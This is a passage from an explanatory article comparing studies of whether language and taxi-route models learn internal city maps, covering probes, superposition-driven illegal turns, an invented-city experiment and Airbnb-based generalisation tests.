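Beckmann and colleagues also fitted a ridge probe for latitude and longitude, training it on the directions of 80% of the intersections and testing it on the rest. At layer 6, R² was 0.988 for both coordinates, so the typical error was about 11% of the spread of the intersections, compared with 80% for Llama-2-70B on the New York list. If the intersections have a north-south spread of 5 km, the error is about 550 m.

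An untrained model with the same architecture scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. These scores are probably well above zero because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, so even random hidden states have similar averages there. The trained model explains about 97% of the variation that this baseline leaves. The comparable figure for Llama-2-70B on New York, measured against the spelling floor, is only 4%.

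The comparison somewhat favours the taxi model, because averaging over many rides removes noise, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had a single hidden state for each name. The held-out intersections were also scattered among the training intersections, so the score doesn't show how well the probe would locate intersections in a neighbourhood left entirely out of its training data.

Beckmann and colleagues show that the model uses the direction from the taxi to its destination, but not that it uses these coordinates. When they removed the part of the hidden state that encodes this direction, the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, though over 99% of turns were still legal.

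The other two taxi models did much worse on the same tests:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted correctly | Success with 75% adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion seems to hold for these two models. But their linear probe recovered the current position over 90% of the time even in these models, so comparing hidden states with averages may miss some information.

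The last two rows come from networks with the same design, which points to the training data as the cause of the difference. Random walks cover streets in many combinations, including ones that no sensible driver would choose. Shortest paths repeat the efficient routes, so a model can learn to predict them without learning how the rest of the streets connect. (The random-walk model also trained on nearly three times as many tokens, which may account for part of its lead.)

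### How crowding causes illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's errors to superposition. The model's hidden state has 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. But there are 4,516 intersections, each with its own direction, and these directions are packed more tightly than that limit requires, with 90% of their variance in only 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48°, so a hidden state that signals one intersection also partly signals others.

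Let *w* be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and θ the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. Without noise, the true intersection scores *w* and the wrong one scores *w* cos θ, so the true one leads by

$$w\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

At an angle of 48°, cos θ is about 0.67. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues restore weak signals to 509, which gives a lead of about 170. In one common type of failure, the median signal is 244, which gives a lead of about 80. Noise in the scores is typically between 50 and 90, and there are thousands of wrong intersections, so one of them sometimes scores higher than the correct one. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

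Most of these slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the wrong intersection usually allows the same turns as the right one. The model also reads its position from hidden states several turns back, which helps it recover.

As a result, similarity between hidden states reflects legal turns more than distance on the map. Among intersections with the same legal turns, nearby pairs are only slightly more similar than distant ones (average cosine similarity of 0.29 against 0.21). A linear probe can still read coordinates from the hidden states almost perfectly, so a test of whether nearby places have similar hidden states could miss a precise map.

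The signal weakens mainly in situations that are rare in training. The origin and destination are typically 9 turns apart in the training data, but 32 turns apart in the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. Moments when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and has at least 20 to go make up only 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours lead to the same situation by pushing the taxi away from its destination.

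Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs from the test with two routes to one intersection. In every pair, both hidden states gave the correct intersection. The 94 pairs that failed the test did so because of errors that came later, during long continuations.

These errors may explain why the reconstructed map looked so strange. If the model represents the taxi at the wrong intersection, its next turns fit the streets there, and the program has to add a nonexistent street to reach them. A random error in a correct route leaves the remaining turns consistent with the taxi's real position, so the program can account for it with a smaller change.

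To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the direction representing the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63% to 72%, and the score on the two-route test from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of position therefore accounts for a good part of the failures, but not all. Vafa and colleagues are right that the model becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, but given the evidence from inside the model, an incoherent map is unlikely to be the main reason.

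### Learning a map from distances and directions

Unlike the taxi models, which were never trained on ordinary language, the model in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Xia, Chen and colleagues invented a 100 by 100 km city with 1,024 sites and continued the model's training on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one site to another. Each site's name was a single new token, so its spelling contained no clue to its location.

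They trained the model on 80% of the pairs of sites. For the other pairs, its answers about distance were off by only 0.11% on average. They then fitted probes to the last-layer hidden states of 90% of the sites and predicted the positions of the rest:

| Training | Probe | Average miss (km) |
|---|---|---|
| None on this city | Nonlinear | 39.2 |
| 40% of pairs | Nonlinear | 2.1 |
| 80% of pairs | Nonlinear | 1.2 |
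| 80% of pairs | Linear | 5.0 |
| Shortest routes only | Nonlinear | 11.3 |

The linear probe's 5 km error corresponds to an R² of 0.97 for one coordinate and 0.99 for the other. A language model can therefore combine separate statements about pairs of places into a map of the whole city that a probe can recover.

The descriptions are "local" only in the sense that each one relates two sites. Xia and colleagues don't mention limiting them to nearby sites. The descriptions are also far more informative than ordinary text. An exact distance and bearing from one known site determine the position of another, so hundreds of such sentences about each site provide much more information than is needed to reconstruct the map.

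The model in the last row learned only from directions for shortest routes, such as going east on a named road for 3 km. Its R² was still 0.89 for both coordinates, so a model can learn a rougher map from routes even when no sentence gives a straight-line distance.

Like the taxi models, these models performed poorly after a disruption. Xia and colleagues took a model trained on both kinds of data and replaced the road at one step of a route it had predicted correctly. The model then chose a valid road for the next step only 12% of the time. They take this as a sign of a fragmented understanding of the road network. The taxi results suggest that the model may instead have learned the map but lose track of its position. Trying to read its position from the hidden states after the disruption would help distinguish these explanations.

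In another version of the experiment, Xia and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of complete sentences, and graded it only on the answers, not the site names. Its average error on distances fell to 0.003%. But a nonlinear probe of the site names had an R² of only 0.46 from east to west and 0.53 from north to south, and missed by an average of 23 km. A model can therefore answer questions about relative position almost perfectly even when a probe of the names recovers only about half of the variation in location.

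This probably isn't what happened with New York. Llama-2 was originally trained to predict every token of ordinary text, including names. Gurnee and Tegmark also checked every layer, whereas Xia and colleagues probed only the last one and could have missed coordinates in earlier layers.

### Recall and generalisation in London and Los Angeles

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* uses text that people wrote about real cities. Airbnb listings provide more than 220,000 short descriptions for each city, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach". The models learn to match these descriptions to locations.

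The study divides each city into grid squares, about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre wide in London, and withholds a random 20% of them from training. It uses descriptions of locations from the training data to test recall, and descriptions of locations in the withheld squares to test generalisation.

The results depend on how the model receives the location. Written as text, two nearby coordinates can differ in several tokens, while two distant ones can share many. The alternative is the continuous code of 144 numbers, which represents location at several scales. A small trained layer converts this code into an embedding, which the model reads in place of a token. The scores below measure how close the generated descriptions are in meaning to the real ones for Los Angeles, where 1 is a perfect match:

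| Model | Text coordinates, recall | Text coordinates, withheld squares | Continuous code, recall | Continuous code, withheld squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.543 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.545 |

Scores fall less in withheld squares when the models use the continuous code. Its advantage there is small, between 0.003 and 0.020, and at most 0.01 in London. For comparison, copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations scores 0.521 in the withheld squares of Los Angeles.

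The gap between recall and generalisation was much clearer with a third way of giving the location, in which the models received only an arbitrary number for each grid square. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.559 on recall, about as well as with coordinates, but 0.493 in withheld squares, which is worse than copying from nearby listings. An unfamiliar square's number doesn't show which squares are next to it. A model can thus recall a great deal about a city without having arranged that information in a way that extends to new places.

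The withheld squares were scattered among the training squares, so the models had to bridge only short gaps. Copying from nearby listings became clearly worse beyond about 200 m, while the tuned models got worse more gradually. In the farthest fifth of test locations, the continuous code alone did best in five of the six combinations of model and city.

Before tuning, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than descriptions drawn at random from the training data. The paper concludes that the original models contain limited knowledge about the two cities. That may be true, but descriptions also score higher when they read like Airbnb listings, and an untuned model would not necessarily write that way.

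### What carries over to general language models

The size of its hidden state probably isn't what keeps Llama-2 from representing a city in detail. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a random-walk model with only 384 numbers in each hidden state. It reached the 90% standard for 99.7% of the intersections and made fewer illegal turns than the larger model. That model had about 12 intersections per number in its hidden state, while Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 numbers, has about 5 sites per number for the New York list.

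However, Llama-2 also has to represent everything else people write about. None of these experiments shows that a model can learn a detailed city map and keep its general abilities. Xia and colleagues report that their training made Qwen lose its general language abilities.

Superposition probably affects general models too, and it could make them confuse sites whose signals are weak. It is a less convincing explanation for New York's low probe score, because even on the difficult test rides, the correct intersection remained readable 99% of the time in the taxi model, though interference occasionally led to a wrong turn.

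The largest difference is in the data. The random-walk dataset contains about a million tokens for every intersection in Manhattan, and nearly every token is a turn that gives some information about the streets. In the invented city, if the dataset covers every pair of sites, the model was trained ten times on exact measurements between each site and about 800 others. The Airbnb data average more than 20 descriptions per grid square in Los Angeles and nearly 90 in London, though they cluster in popular areas. Ordinary text may mention a small church in Queens only a few times, usually without a distance or a direction.
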